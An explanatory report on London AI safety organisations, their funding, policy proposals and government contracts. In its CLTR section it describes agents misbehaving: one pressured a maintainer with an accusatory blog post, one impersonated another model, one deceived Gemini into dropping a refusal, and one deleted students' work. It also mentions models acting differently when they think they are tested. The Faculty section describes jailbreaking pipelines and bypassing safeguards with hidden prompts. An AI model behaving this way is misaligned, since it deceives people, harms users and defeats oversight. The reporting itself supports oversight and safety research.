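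Evaluation awareness makes test results less informative, and models' written reasoning is becoming harder to read. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, and could not fully understand it. Developers could train another model to translate, but Hobbhahn called that "a very brittle solution" because people would then have to trust the second model's translation.

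Apollo's results support both parts of this warning, although the company also has a commercial interest in it. Hobbhahn recommended independent evaluation throughout a model's development and stronger monitoring, and Apollo sells both. Hobbhahn also asked that people keep the ability to inspect how models reason, which would help Apollo but also anyone else who needs to check a model, including its developer.

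## The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, advice to government on extreme risks

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) advises the British government on how to quickly notice and respond to harm caused by dangerous behaviour in AI models. Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther founded the think tank in 2019. It was previously called Alpenglow, according to EA Forum (2023), and that word is still part of its legal name. Dannreuther had worked in seven government departments, most recently as a strategy consultant at the Cabinet Office, according to CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to humanity's survival.

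CLTR's founders thought that day-to-day politics left ministers and officials too little time to prepare for rare disasters. Covid-19 reached Britain within three months of the company's incorporation and has been CLTR's standard example of such a disaster ever since. Its policy units cover AI, biosecurity and how government manages risk in general. CLTR also counts nuclear weapons and extreme climate change as extreme risks but does not work on them.

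### Staff and money

CLTR almost doubled its staff in the year to November 2024, from eight to 15, according to Endole. It had £3.84 million in the bank but net assets of £272, because its liabilities almost equalled its assets. That probably reflects accounting rather than financial trouble, since companies often record unspent grants as money they owe. The accounts do not include its income. Dannreuther left the board at the end of that year, shortly after Piers Millett and Gabriella Overödder joined.

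The Survival and Flourishing Fund was an important early donor to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR). CLTR also received $100,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund, and its 2022 annual report mentions more than £1 million from a private foundation, according to EA Forum. CLTR's *New grant announcement and match fund now live* (2024) reports that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended £4 million over three years and offered to match other donations up to a further £3 million.

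If CLTR received all the matching funds, it would have £10 million, with £7 million from one foundation. The grant is for general support, so CLTR can decide how to spend it. But if the foundation stopped funding it, CLTR would have to shrink or quickly find other large donors.

### Working near the ministries

CLTR offers officials what it calls "extra hands". It briefs them privately, looks for weaknesses in their policies and brings officials together with academics and companies at workshops. It also helps outside specialists take temporary posts in government. An office in Whitehall is useful for this work because officials may be able to discuss a draft in person even when they can't circulate it, and may need an answer the same afternoon. ControlAI, by contrast, needs politicians to take a public position.

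Some of the advice from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is public. Its *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry* summarises evidence that Jess Whittlestone, then its head of AI policy, co-wrote for a Commons committee. The evidence recommended giving regulators a source of outside expertise that could also spot gaps between their responsibilities. It also suggested that Britain might need rules that applied across industries and anticipated extreme risks. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023) is a guide for policymakers that CLTR produced with CETaS, the security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

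### A system for reporting AI incidents

CLTR proposed that Britain report AI incidents as airlines and hospitals report accidents, to authorities that investigate them and warn others. It published the proposal shortly before the July 2024 general election, as Verdict reported. Shaffer Shane noted in *AI incident reporting* that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) nevertheless had no central, up-to-date picture of incidents such as failures in public services, misuse of AI to develop biological weapons, or harm to people who trust an AI therapist.

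Tommy Shaffer Shane, who later became CLTR's director of AI policy, asked DSIT to take three steps:

1. Create a system for public bodies to report failures of their own AI, perhaps by extending the standard under which they already publish details of the algorithms they use.
2. Commission regulators to find the most worrying gaps in existing reporting, and consult experts about them.
3. Build a team that can monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a trial database that might eventually collect reports from every regulator.

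If a benefits office's AI system wrongly stopped payments to 400 people, the office would report this to DSIT, which could check whether other departments used the same system and warn them. At present, each department might discover the fault separately or learn of it from the press.

These first steps would put most of the work on government and very little on AI companies. That made them fairly easy to adopt, but a developer that noticed its own model deceiving customers could still choose not to report it. CLTR addressed this gap in its next major proposal.

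### Powers for an AI emergency

In September 2025, during the week of Labour's annual conference, CLTR published a report with 34 proposals for the government's long-delayed AI bill. Shaffer Shane, who wrote it, told TIME that in a crisis ministers might pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything". Existing emergency laws were 20 to 50 years old, and Parliament had not written them with AI in mind.

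CLTR based its approach on Britain's plans for biological threats. Gevao describes the approach in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary from the law firm Burges Salmon. The government would gather information about threats from frontier AI, manage known risks with companies, rehearse its response, and have legal powers to direct companies during an acute incident. AI companies would have to report serious incidents and take part in the rehearsals, and the government would publish a national AI security strategy.

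The powers matter most when a company is slow to help. If criminals used an American company's model to attack British water suppliers, ministers could today ask the company to explain what the model had done, block the attackers and, in the worst case, suspend access in Britain. CLTR's proposal would let them order it to do all three. Such an order could cover a model running on a server in Virginia, provided the company obeyed, whereas ControlAI's kill-switch amendment would not have applied there.

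An order of this kind cannot withdraw an openly distributed model from people who have already downloaded it, and suspending a popular model would also take it away from hospitals, businesses and the security teams trying to stop the attack. Rehearsals would help officials learn who depends on which model before they have to decide whether to suspend one.

The plan includes some regulation, namely compulsory reporting and emergency orders, although TIME presented it as a way to prepare for the consequences of AI without regulating the models. It would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Shaffer Shane said that preparing for emergencies meant accepting that more dangerous models would be in wider use "than you would ideally want". ControlAI does not accept this, at least for superintelligence.

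### Looking for scheming on social media

CLTR has also built a prototype of the monitoring it wants governments to have. Existing incident databases rely heavily on news stories, which favour deaths and human drama over a technical failure on somebody's computer, and reports can take months to appear in them. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked instead at what users of the social network X posted about their own AI systems between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. They proceeded as follows:

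1. They collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.
2. A cheap language model removed the posts that were clearly irrelevant and kept the doubtful ones, leaving 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read these posts and their screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It gave 895 of them at least 5, the score for clear evidence that an ordinary mistake explained less well than misalignment or concealment.
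4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

They called these incidents "scheming-related", a much broader term than scheming. It includes cases where an agent openly ignores its instructions. Of the 698 incidents, 516 received the lowest qualifying score, which allows for partial evidence, minor misbehaviour or some doubt about the report. Only one scored 8, and none scored 9.

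The incident that scored 8 involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly call for anything like this. The attempt to pressure Shambaugh was alarming, but it was public, and the researchers classed it as strategic misalignment, not scheming.

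Other cases fit the word better. A user asked one agent to start Claude Opus, but the agent failed to do so and then pretended to be Opus for seven hours. Another agent, Claude Code, asked Google's Gemini to transcribe a video. When Gemini refused, Claude Code told it that the transcript was for people with hearing impairments.

Most of the harm was small or reversible. In one of the worse cases, Claude Code deleted a live system that held two and a half years of students' submitted work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledged that misunderstood instructions might explain the most damaging incidents better than scheming does.

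The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general 1.3-fold, so a general increase in complaints can't easily account for the trend. But people also began using many more agents during those months, after the release of the OpenClaw agent software and several new coding models, and this could have raised the number of incidents even if each agent misbehaved no more often than before. To tell whether agents became more likely to scheme, researchers would need to know how many times agents had an opportunity to scheme and did not, and only the companies have records that could show this.

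The automatic scoring adds another uncertainty. The researchers tested it on 52 posts, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Claude's agreement with the human reviewers was 0.77, compared with 0.70 between the two reviewers. That is a good result, but only about one screened post in 200 scored 5 or more. If Claude wrongly gave one irrelevant post in 500 a score that high, it would add about 370 false reports, and a test on 52 posts would probably miss such a rare error. Some of the posts were also about Claude models, including Opus 4.6 itself.

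Users' reports can mislead in other ways:

- **Fakes and exaggeration.** Nobody can alter a conversation that a chatbot company hosts at a shared link, but anyone can edit a screenshot or leave out the instruction that caused the behaviour.
- **Confessions.** Several reports relied partly on a model admitting, when its user confronted it, that it had lied. A model can produce a confession because the user seems to want one, so the confession is weak evidence of a motive.
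- **Missing cases.** Programmers and AI enthusiasts are probably overrepresented on X. Employees may be unable to publish their employers' conversations, and a user whom a model deceives successfully has nothing to report.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues recognised most of these problems. They compared their method with Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. A single report proves little, but officials can use a sudden cluster of reports to decide what to investigate.

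The method avoids one weakness of laboratory tests, since nobody designed these situations to provoke misbehaviour. It can't detect sandbagging, which requires a test, but it did reveal several models that treated real conversations as tests and changed their behaviour accordingly.

The AI Security Institute paid for the prototype and the report through its Challenge Fund. Twelve of the institute's researchers had criticised the field for relying on anecdotes. CLTR's work gave the field many more cases but did not establish how often such cases occur. The report recommended that AI safety institutes, among others, invest in this kind of monitoring, and such investment could bring CLTR more work.

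OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international incident monitor, described nearly 700 documented cases of disobedience, evasion and deception without mentioning that most had received the lowest qualifying score.

### Evidence of influence

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) called 2023 "a pivotal year" for influencing resilience to extreme risks. Outsiders can't easily check claims of influence like this, because an official who changes a draft after a private briefing seldom records whose idea it was. In August 2023, Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommended CLTR to donors.

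That same August, the government included AI in its National Risk Register for the first time, Tech Monitor reported. CLTR had wanted officials to take such risks seriously since at least 2021, when Mercer and Dannreuther published *Future Proof* with the philosopher Toby Ord and eight others. But ChatGPT had been available for eight months and ministers were already planning the Bletchley Park summit, so they had plenty of reasons to add AI to the register without CLTR's advice.

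The connection between CLTR's proposals and government policy is clearer on incident reporting. CLTR proposed a reporting system in 2024, then emergency exercises and compulsory reports from companies in 2025. The Cabinet Office's October 2026 announcement covered both reporting serious AI incidents and preparing for AI emergencies.

CLTR had therefore worked out a version of the policy at least a year before ministers took it up, though this does not show that CLTR persuaded them. Shaffer Shane wrote in 2024 that the American and Chinese governments, the EU and a broad consensus of experts already favoured incident reporting, so officials could have taken the idea from any of them. The Hugging Face attack and ControlAI's campaign had also put pressure on ministers before they took up the policy.

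Ministers were less receptive to CLTR's proposal for a power to restrict access to an AI model in a crisis. The Cabinet Office rejected emergency powers of this kind in September 2026. In November a Commons committee complained that Britain had no such power. CLTR had made the same complaint in September 2025.

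## Longview Philanthropy, advising large donors

Longview Philanthropy wants to solve problems like CLTR's dependence on one American foundation by bringing in other rich donors. Its largest programme is AI, and it also has programmes on nuclear weapons policy and biosecurity.

### History, staff and money

Natalie Cargill, a former London barrister, founded Longview in 2018. Prism the Gift Fund (2019) described Cargill as the founder of Effective Giving UK when it invited donors to a panel discussion in April 2019, so Longview probably had that name at first.

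Until February 2024, Longview was a project of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), an Oxford charity formerly called the Centre for Effective Altruism. The charity also housed the Centre for the Governance of AI and BlueDot Impact, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2024). EA Forum's *Longview Philanthropy* reports that by July 2022 Longview had received $15 million from the Future Fund, the philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and $500,000 from Open Philanthropy.

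FTX went bankrupt that November. The Oxford charity agreed to pay £3.34 million, covering all its projects, to settle the bankruptcy estate's claims on money it had received from FTX. The Charity Commission opened an inquiry and later found that the trustees had acted quickly and met their legal duties. In November 2023 the trustees decided to turn every project into an independent organisation, and Longview was one of the first to leave.

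Cargill left the board of Longview's British company in November 2024, and the website now lists Cargill only as founder. Simran Dhaliwal, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, is chief executive. Ten of the 35 staff listed on Longview's website work in AI grantmaking, up from two early in 2025. Longview also has offices in Washington and San Francisco, according to its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*.

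Longview does not charge the donors it advises. Other donors cover its running costs, and a profile on the EA Forum names Open Philanthropy, Justin Rockefeller and Martin Crowley among them. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy* lists an October 2024 grant of $15,961,273 for operating costs. At the end of that year the British company had £10.7 million in the bank and 11 employees, according to Endole's *Longview INC. Ltd*. Its liabilities almost equalled its assets, as CLTR's did.

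Longview Philanthropy (2025) announced in *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* that by November 2025 it had directed more than $50 million to over 50 projects that year. The total includes grants from its own funds and grants that donors made on its advice. It covers AI, nuclear weapons and biosecurity, with no separate figure for AI.

### How a donor's money reaches a project

Longview offers its full service to people who give more than $1 million a year. If a donor wanted to reduce the risks from AI, Longview's staff would brief them on the subject, arrange meetings with researchers and other donors, help them work out a strategy, and then suggest particular grants.

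Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes how the staff find these grants. They draw up a longlist from their own research and from outside experts, then investigate the most promising projects in two stages. In the first, they ask what the grant would achieve, how good the people are, why it might fail and what would happen if Longview did not recommend it. In the second, they resolve the open questions, settle the budget and write down predictions about the results. Longview recommends the grant only if at least two members of the team think it exceptional.

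The entrepreneur would receive a written report giving the reasons for the grant, the best case against it, and the predictions with their probabilities. If the entrepreneur agreed, Longview would check the recipient's governance and legal registration. The money might come from the entrepreneur's own foundation or from a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which a donor suggests grants. Longview's staff would check on the project after the grant and investigate it again before recommending a renewal.

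Donors to a pooled fund leave the final choice of recipients to Longview's fund managers, so a project with an urgent need doesn't have to wait while several donors read a report. Longview says it can pay for urgent work within days. But the donors give up their veto, so they may be paying for projects they would have turned down.

People who give between $100,000 and $1 million a year get a simpler service. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Longview is now offering AI grant recommendations to donors*, they can have an introductory call, see the AI team's best recommendations and pay into a private fund. Longview expects them to be convinced already that AI risk deserves their money.

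Until recently, anyone could give to the Emerging Challenges Fund, which opened in August 2022. More than 2,000 people contributed, and it granted more than $3.5 million across all of Longview's causes. Longview announced the fund's closure in 2026, explaining that a public fund takes sustained attention and that Longview is better at advising major donors.

### Emergency money for the EU's code of practice

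One of the Emerging Challenges Fund's largest grants concerned a code of practice that would tell developers of general-purpose AI models how to comply with the European Union's AI Act. In 2024 the EU invited civil society groups to help draft the code. The groups needed money quickly to take part, whereas AI companies could easily afford to send their own experts.

The fund's managers add two criteria to Longview's usual ones. A project must have a clear public explanation of how it will do good, and the managers prefer projects that benefit from having many donors. The European groups met both criteria because their purpose was easy to explain and they would be more credible in the negotiations if no single interest group funded them.

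Longview allocated $733,000 to six organisations, more than half of what the fund gave that year. Kindora's *Longview Philanthropy USA Inc*, a summary of American tax filings, lists three payments whose stated purpose was to improve AI governance in Europe: $219,000 to Rethink Priorities, $51,000 to the Players Philanthropy Fund and $18,843 to the AI Objectives Institute. These payments total $288,843 and are probably part of the $733,000, of which they would make up about two-fifths. All three recipients are American, so some of the money for the European work probably reached its staff through an American nonprofit.

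### The AI programme in 2025 and 2026

Longview's AI grants support technical research and policy work. In 2025 its staff prioritized areas they thought other funders had neglected, including US policy advocacy and hardware-enabled mechanisms. These mechanisms are features built into AI chips that could, for example, let inspectors verify what the chips are being used for. The AI team includes specialists in preventing the theft or sabotage of advanced models and in how countries other than the United States and China might govern AI.

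The main vehicle for this is the Frontier AI Fund, a private fund Longview started in late 2024. It had raised $8.6 million by the time Longview advertised it to donors in 2025. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* says the fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, for work ranging from engineering to advocacy.

The tax filings give some idea of who usually receives grants. Kindora lists 15 grants, worth $6.2 million, under 2026. They were probably made in 2025, because the grants Kindora lists under 2025 match ones that Impala's *LONGVIEW PHILANTHROPY USA INC* dates to 2024. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical experts in government, received $1.6 million. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, received $1,052,000 to expand, and the evaluator METR received $173,000. The other recipients include universities and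 nuclear policy groups.

The $6.2 million is at most about an eighth of what Longview says it directed in 2025. Donors probably paid much of the difference directly to projects, so it would not appear in Longview's filing.

### Whether AI systems can have experiences

Longview also pays for research into whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests that matter morally. In May 2025 it launched the Digital Sentience Consortium with two other funders, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures, to offer fellowships and project grants. The consortium attracted more good proposals than it could fund. Longview told donors that about $2.5 million of vetted projects still needed money, according to a notice reproduced in Granted AI's *Digital Sentience Fund*.

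Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* invited a second round of applications by July 2026. Longview expected most project grants to start at between $50,000 and $2 million, and offered researchers $55,000 to $150,000 a year. It worries that people might ignore the interests of an AI system that has experiences, or become so attached to one that doesn't that they resist measures to control it.

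In *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, zdgroff and Longview Philanthropy (2026) put more weight than in the first round on how society should respond if many people come to believe that AI systems deserve moral consideration. They also wanted more research on what it would mean for a model to experience something as good or bad, which they thought researchers had neglected in favour of whether models are conscious at all.

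About half of the money in this area has gone to attracting and training new specialists, and about 40 per cent to research. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Longview's 2025 announcement, recommended the Frontier AI Fund but not the one for digital sentience. Stein-Perlman expected broad recruitment to produce people who study the welfare of today's chatbots, and thought it more important to ask what kinds of digital minds will exist in the far future, but held this view only weakly. Zach Freitas-Groff, who manages the fund, replied that almost nobody has the necessary expertise yet. A funder can choose to recruit lawyers or neuroscientists and suggest topics to them, but can't control what they go on to study. The two agreed that the long-term questions matter most, but disagreed about whether a field that starts with present-day systems will ever get to them.

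### How much goes to Britain

Very little of the AI funding that Longview has publicly accounted for went to British organisations. The Emerging Challenges Fund's lists for 2023 and 2024, published on the EA Forum, include six grants wholly or partly about AI.

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | FAR.AI | $100,000 | United States |
| 2023 | Harvard University | $110,000 | United States |
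| 2023 | METR | $220,000 | United States |
| 2024 | Six civil society organisations | $733,000 | European Union, partly through American nonprofits |
| 2024 | Horizon Institute for Public Service | $150,000 | United States |
| 2024 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $150,000 | London |

CLTR's grant was the only one of the six that went to a named British recipient, and it made up about 10 per cent of the $1,463,000. Part of the grant was for biosecurity. None of the 15 more recent grants in Kindora's list went to Britain, but this is weak evidence, because American nonprofits report foreign grants on a separate form. Longview might also have directed money to British groups through its private funds or its advice to individuals.

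### More donors, but perhaps the same opinions

Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* makes the main argument for such an adviser. Longview vets projects itself and brings in new donors, which makes organisations less dependent on a few funders. This helps even if every donor supports the same projects. An organisation with four donors can carry on after losing one, whereas the collapse of FTX showed the risk of relying on a single source. Some projects also can't take money from the largest foundations, or would look less independent if they did. Longview argues that a donation that fills such a gap can be worth several times as much as one from an existing donor.

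It is less clear that Longview adds a second opinion. If Coefficient Giving's staff wrongly reject a good project, a new donor can correct the mistake only by judging the project differently, and an adviser who asks the same experts will often reach the same conclusion. CLTR received $150,000 through Longview in the same year as its £4 million grant from Open Philanthropy, so Longview added a little money to an organisation that the dominant foundation already favoured. The emergency grants in Europe and the early support for research on digital minds are better evidence of independent judgement.

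Longview's own funding complicates the argument further. In 2024, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, granted Longview more for its running costs than the Emerging Challenges Fund has given away in total. Nothing in the public record suggests that the foundation tells Longview what to recommend, but donors who want advice independent of Coefficient Giving should know about this funding.

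Personal connections are hard to avoid in such a small field. Richard Parr joined the board of Longview's British company in November 2024, and Endole also links Parr to CLTR's legal entity. Longview may well have approved CLTR's grant before then, and there is no sign that Parr was involved. According to Longview, Justin Rockefeller, who helps fund its operations, has also sat on the board of its American nonprofit. Many charities have donors on their boards, and neither case is evidence of wrongdoing.

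Longview's safeguards deal with some conflicts of interest better than others. Its advice is free, so it earns no commission on grants. It also refuses money from frontier AI companies and their leaders, which removes the most obvious conflict, although employees and outside investors can also own valuable shares. The written case against each grant gives donors a reason to say no. But Longview's description of its grantmaking contains no rule for staff who used to work for an applicant or are friends with the applicant's director. Apollo Research, by contrast, publishes rules on when its staff must stay out of an evaluation.

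Outsiders also have little way to check the results. Longview sends the reports of its private funds only to donors, and offers the Frontier AI Fund's first report to people considering a gift of more than $100,000. It says that confidentiality lets it support riskier or more sensitive projects. That is a fair reason for secrecy about, say, the security of an AI company's models, but a weaker one for withholding a grant to a training course. Now that the Emerging Challenges Fund has closed, the public will lose its most detailed regular account of where Longview's AI money goes. Longview already records numerical predictions for each grant, so it could publish the older ones alongside the outcomes, leaving out sensitive projects.

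## Faculty and the British government as a customer for AI safety work

Public records show three AI safety contracts between the British government and Faculty, a London company that started in data science and now belongs to the consultancy Accenture. Officials have to publish whom they paid, how much and roughly for what, so government contracts leave a clearer public record than Longview's private funds.

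### From data science to model testing

Marc Warner co-founded Faculty in 2014 and still runs it. Its customers include the NHS, the Ministry of Defence and OpenAI, according to The Stack (2026). Before the 2016 referendum it analysed data for Vote Leave, the main campaign for Brexit. In *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech*, Jolly (2025) wrote that Faculty mainly resells other companies' models, notably OpenAI's, and advises governments and industry on using them. Faculty does not train large general models itself, though it helps some customers develop specialised ones.

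Faculty has said it has worked on AI safety for a decade, including on countering terrorism and child sexual abuse. This is a broad sense of safety, and much of the work concerns harm that people do to one another. That work differs from testing what a powerful general model could do in the wrong hands. Faculty's first government contract for such testing ran from 5 September to 3 November 2023, ending the day after the summit at Bletchley Park. It was worth £487,325, according to Contracts Finder (2023), an online register of public contracts.

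The Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became AISI, chose Faculty without a competition because of a "unique capability" that officials did not identify in the notice. According to the government's announcement, copied in North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023), Faculty and two other new contractors, Advai and Gryphon Scientific, would study how AI systems could improve people's abilities in specialised fields. A model that lets beginners do expert work might help chemistry students but also people trying to make weapons.

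The second contract was the largest, at £1,054,475 for three months from 11 January 2024. Contracts Finder (2024) lists four tasks. One was a "jailbreaking pipeline", presumably an automated way to write and test prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. Another concerned spear-phishing, the use of deceptive messages written for a particular victim. The other two dealt with multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and with the obfuscation of biological data.

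Under the third contract, from November 2024 to March 2025, Faculty surveyed the safeguards of commercial AI systems for £298,630. According to the notice on Contracts Finder (2024), AISI wanted a map of the points where someone could attack a system, the methods they could use and the defences they would face. For example, a chatbot might have one filter for users' questions and another for its answers. A useful survey would record whether a question hidden in an uploaded picture gets past the first filter, and whether the second catches the reply.

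The three contracts total £1.84 million, a small part of the at least £26.6 million in government contracts that Faculty had won by early 2025, according to Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI*. The customers included the health, education and culture departments. BidStats' *Faculty Science*, a summary of award notices up to late 2024, counts nine public buyers in a year and puts the largest contract at £8 million.

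In August 2025 Faculty won a two-year, £1.5 million contract to try out AI tools in support of the "reset" of Britain's relations with the European Union (Contracts Finder, 2025). In September the Home Office made it a partner for building AI infrastructure, under a contract with an initial value of £600,000 and a possible total of £6 million (Contracts Finder, 2025).

Faculty has sold OpenAI's models and tested models for the government, and it also works directly for AI developers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Accenture To Buy UK AI Group Faculty In Billion Dollar Deal* names OpenAI and Anthropic among Faculty's collaborators.

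### Military drones and conflicts of interest

In January 2025 the Guardian reported that Faculty was also developing AI for military drones. The information came from a business partner, the British start-up Hadean, which had advertised Faculty's experience putting AI models on uncrewed aircraft. According to the Morning Star, Hadean said the two companies were working on identifying subjects and tracking moving objects.

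Rainbow Radio's *British AI startup with government ties is developing tech for military drones* (2025), a reprint of the Guardian's story, adds that the joint work was understood not to include weapons targeting. Faculty would not say whether it was working on drones that could kill, citing confidentiality agreements. A spokesperson said Faculty's models helped defence customers build "safer, more robust solutions", and that the company had rigorous ethical policies and followed the Ministry of Defence's AI guidelines. The Guardian also disclosed that its owner, the Scott Trust, had a minority stake in Faculty through a venture fund.

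Digital Watch's *Faculty AI develops AI for military drones* reports concern among critics, including members of the Green Party, that the combination of Faculty's many government contracts and its ties to both OpenAI and defence firms creates potential conflicts of interest in its AI safety work.

Faculty's tie to OpenAI is a more direct problem than its drone work, which does not by itself make the company a worse judge of a chatbot's safeguards. The safeguards survey covered "selected closed-source" systems, those whose developers keep the models private, and officials did not name them. If OpenAI's models were among them, AISI was paying Faculty to find weaknesses in a product that Faculty also sold. The signed order form, published on Contracts Finder (2024), contains no special terms, so any protection against this conflict had to come from the government's standard conditions. Faculty's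 answer to the Guardian dealt with the ethics of its defence work but did not resolve the question about OpenAI.

### Accenture's purchase

On 6 January 2026, Accenture agreed to buy Faculty. Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) reported that about 400 employees would move to Accenture and that the companies did not disclose the terms, so the "billion dollar" price in some headlines is unconfirmed. Accenture (2026) announced on 16 March that it had completed the purchase. Warner remained Faculty's chief executive and also became Accenture's chief technology officer and a member of its global management committee.

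Faculty is no longer independent in the ordinary sense, since its owner, Accenture, can decide which work it accepts and what happens to its safety team. But Accenture does not train frontier models, so Faculty does not answer to a developer whose models it might test. Selling Faculty to OpenAI or Google would have hurt its credibility much more.

Accenture, Faculty's new owner, has its own interest in the results of the safety work because it earns money by helping organisations adopt AI. Its chief executive said that with Faculty it would lead in "the safe, widespread adoption of AI". eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* presented Faculty's safety work as a central theme of the deal, because regulators and large customers now ask about it. A consultancy has good reason to want systems that do not fail for its clients, but less reason to publicise a finding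 that clients should wait a year before using a popular model. The purchase also did not settle the argument about defence, since both companies already supplied the Ministry of Defence, according to Resilience Media.

### Five ways of working with the state

Faculty's contracts are only one of the ways in which officials get help from outside groups.

| Form | What officials get | Example | Figure |
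|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A product or service that they specify | Faculty's research of early 2024 | £1,054,475 |
| Research grant | Research that the applicant proposes | CLTR's monitoring of social media | Grants of £50,000 to £200,000 on offer |
| Research partnership | Joint work, with or without payment | Apollo Research and the Frontier AI Taskforce | One of 11 partners |
| Secondment | A specialist's time inside government | The Collective Intelligence Project | Two co-founders |
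| Informal advice | Recommendations and answers to questions | Apollo Research in autumn 2023 | Two sets of recommendations |

Grants differ from contracts mainly in that the researchers choose the question. AISI's Challenge Fund, for which Contracts Finder (2025) gives the range in the table, invited researchers to propose their own projects by August 2025. AISI can also pay for tests through an intermediary. In October 2024 it hired the London firm Smarter Society to run a fund for buying evaluations from outside developers, under a contract that Contracts Finder (2025) values at £2.3 million. The notice does not separate the firm's own costs from any payments to the developers.

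"Partnership" is the vaguest of these terms. In October 2023 the Taskforce's chair reported 11 partner organisations (Hogarth, 2023). The full report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) names them all, three of which were London groups: Faculty, Advai and Apollo Research. Faculty had a contract for almost half a million pounds. The report describes Apollo's part as helping officials understand how people might lose control of AI systems, and gives no sum.

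AISI's payment to Apollo is hard to trace. Apollo Research (2024) reported that AISI had contracted it to build evaluations of models' ability to deceive, but its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, signed Apollo's contracts at the time. Contracts Finder (2024) lists a contract with Rethink Priorities to create "suites of tasks" for evaluating AI systems between January and March 2024, which AISI extended from £155,012 to £232,518. This may well be Apollo's contract, but Rethink Priorities also sponsored other projects. The notice does not name the group that did the work, so a reader searching the register for Apollo would miss it.

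Besides buying products, the government brings in people on secondment. In September 2023 the two co-founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that designs new ways of governing technology, agreed to join the Taskforce temporarily to develop tests of AI's effects on society, according to the Taskforce's first progress report, Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). The project is not a London organisation, but CLTR has helped other specialists take similar posts.

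Informal advice costs the government the least and is the hardest kind of work to track. Apollo published recommendations for the Bletchley Park summit and for AISI in autumn 2023, and answered officials' questions on subjects such as incident databases. CLTR does much of its advisory work in private.

### From tender to finished test

Most of AISI's later purchases of research went through a dynamic purchasing system, which is a list of approved suppliers that can bid for government work on AI. Faculty's safeguards survey and a contract with Rethink Priorities for tests of hacking ability show the usual course:

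1. AISI describes what it needs and sets a deadline. For the safeguards survey, bids were due at noon on 16 September 2024.
2. Officials score the bids. They chose Faculty on 16 October.
3. The two sides agree an order form, which fixes the dates, the charges and the main subcontractors and refers to a detailed specification. Faculty named two subcontractors, Blacksmiths Group and Tulpa, and began work on 11 November.
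4. The supplier builds the product and reports on its progress. Rethink Priorities had to hold weekly meetings with officials, especially at the start.
5. AISI checks the results against agreed milestones. If Rethink Priorities missed two in a month, this counted as a critical failure.
6. AISI can then run the finished test on one model after another.

The hacking tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which an engineer hides a string of characters, the flag, on a practice computer that has a known weakness. The AI system gets access to a network and an instruction to find the flag. Returning the right characters shows that it has broken in, so a program can score the attempt without a human judge. AISI wanted tests of the separate skills that an attack requires, according to Contracts Finder (2025), so one exercise might involve stealing a password and another using it to reach a second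 machine. The contract called for private tests, since a model that has already read the solution on the internet can pass without being able to hack.

Price matters less than quality in at least some of these competitions. In 2025 AISI sought a partner to research and test models' cyber abilities and their capacity to act autonomously. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records that quality carried 70 per cent of the marks, price 20 and social value 10. A lead of ten marks out of 100 on quality would therefore offset a lead of 35 on price. Eighteen organisations bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized, and Rethink Priorities UK, based in Eastbourne, won a contract worth up to £5 million.

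Officials awarded Faculty's first two contracts directly, relying on a rule that allows this when, for technical reasons, only one supplier can do the work. The second notice on Find a Tender (2024), the other government register, records only one tender and lists price as the sole criterion.

Officials gave the same reason, in almost the same words, for hiring Rethink Priorities in Find Tender's *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* and the New York firm Trail of Bits in Find Tender's *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024), so Faculty did not get special treatment in this respect. Trail of Bits received £255,600 to evaluate models' guardrails in the same month that Faculty began work on jailbreaking. Both firms were studying how to get past safeguards, and officials did not publish enough for a competitor to see what it would have had to match, though each firm may have had a method that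 nobody else could offer.

Lack of time is a more convincing explanation for the first award. In early September 2023 the summit was eight weeks away, and the safeguards survey took eight weeks just to get from the bidding deadline to the start of work. At that pace, a competition would not have produced a contractor until the summit was ending. But officials recorded a technical reason, so the public file doesn't show whether urgency was the deciding factor.

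### What a supplier may publish

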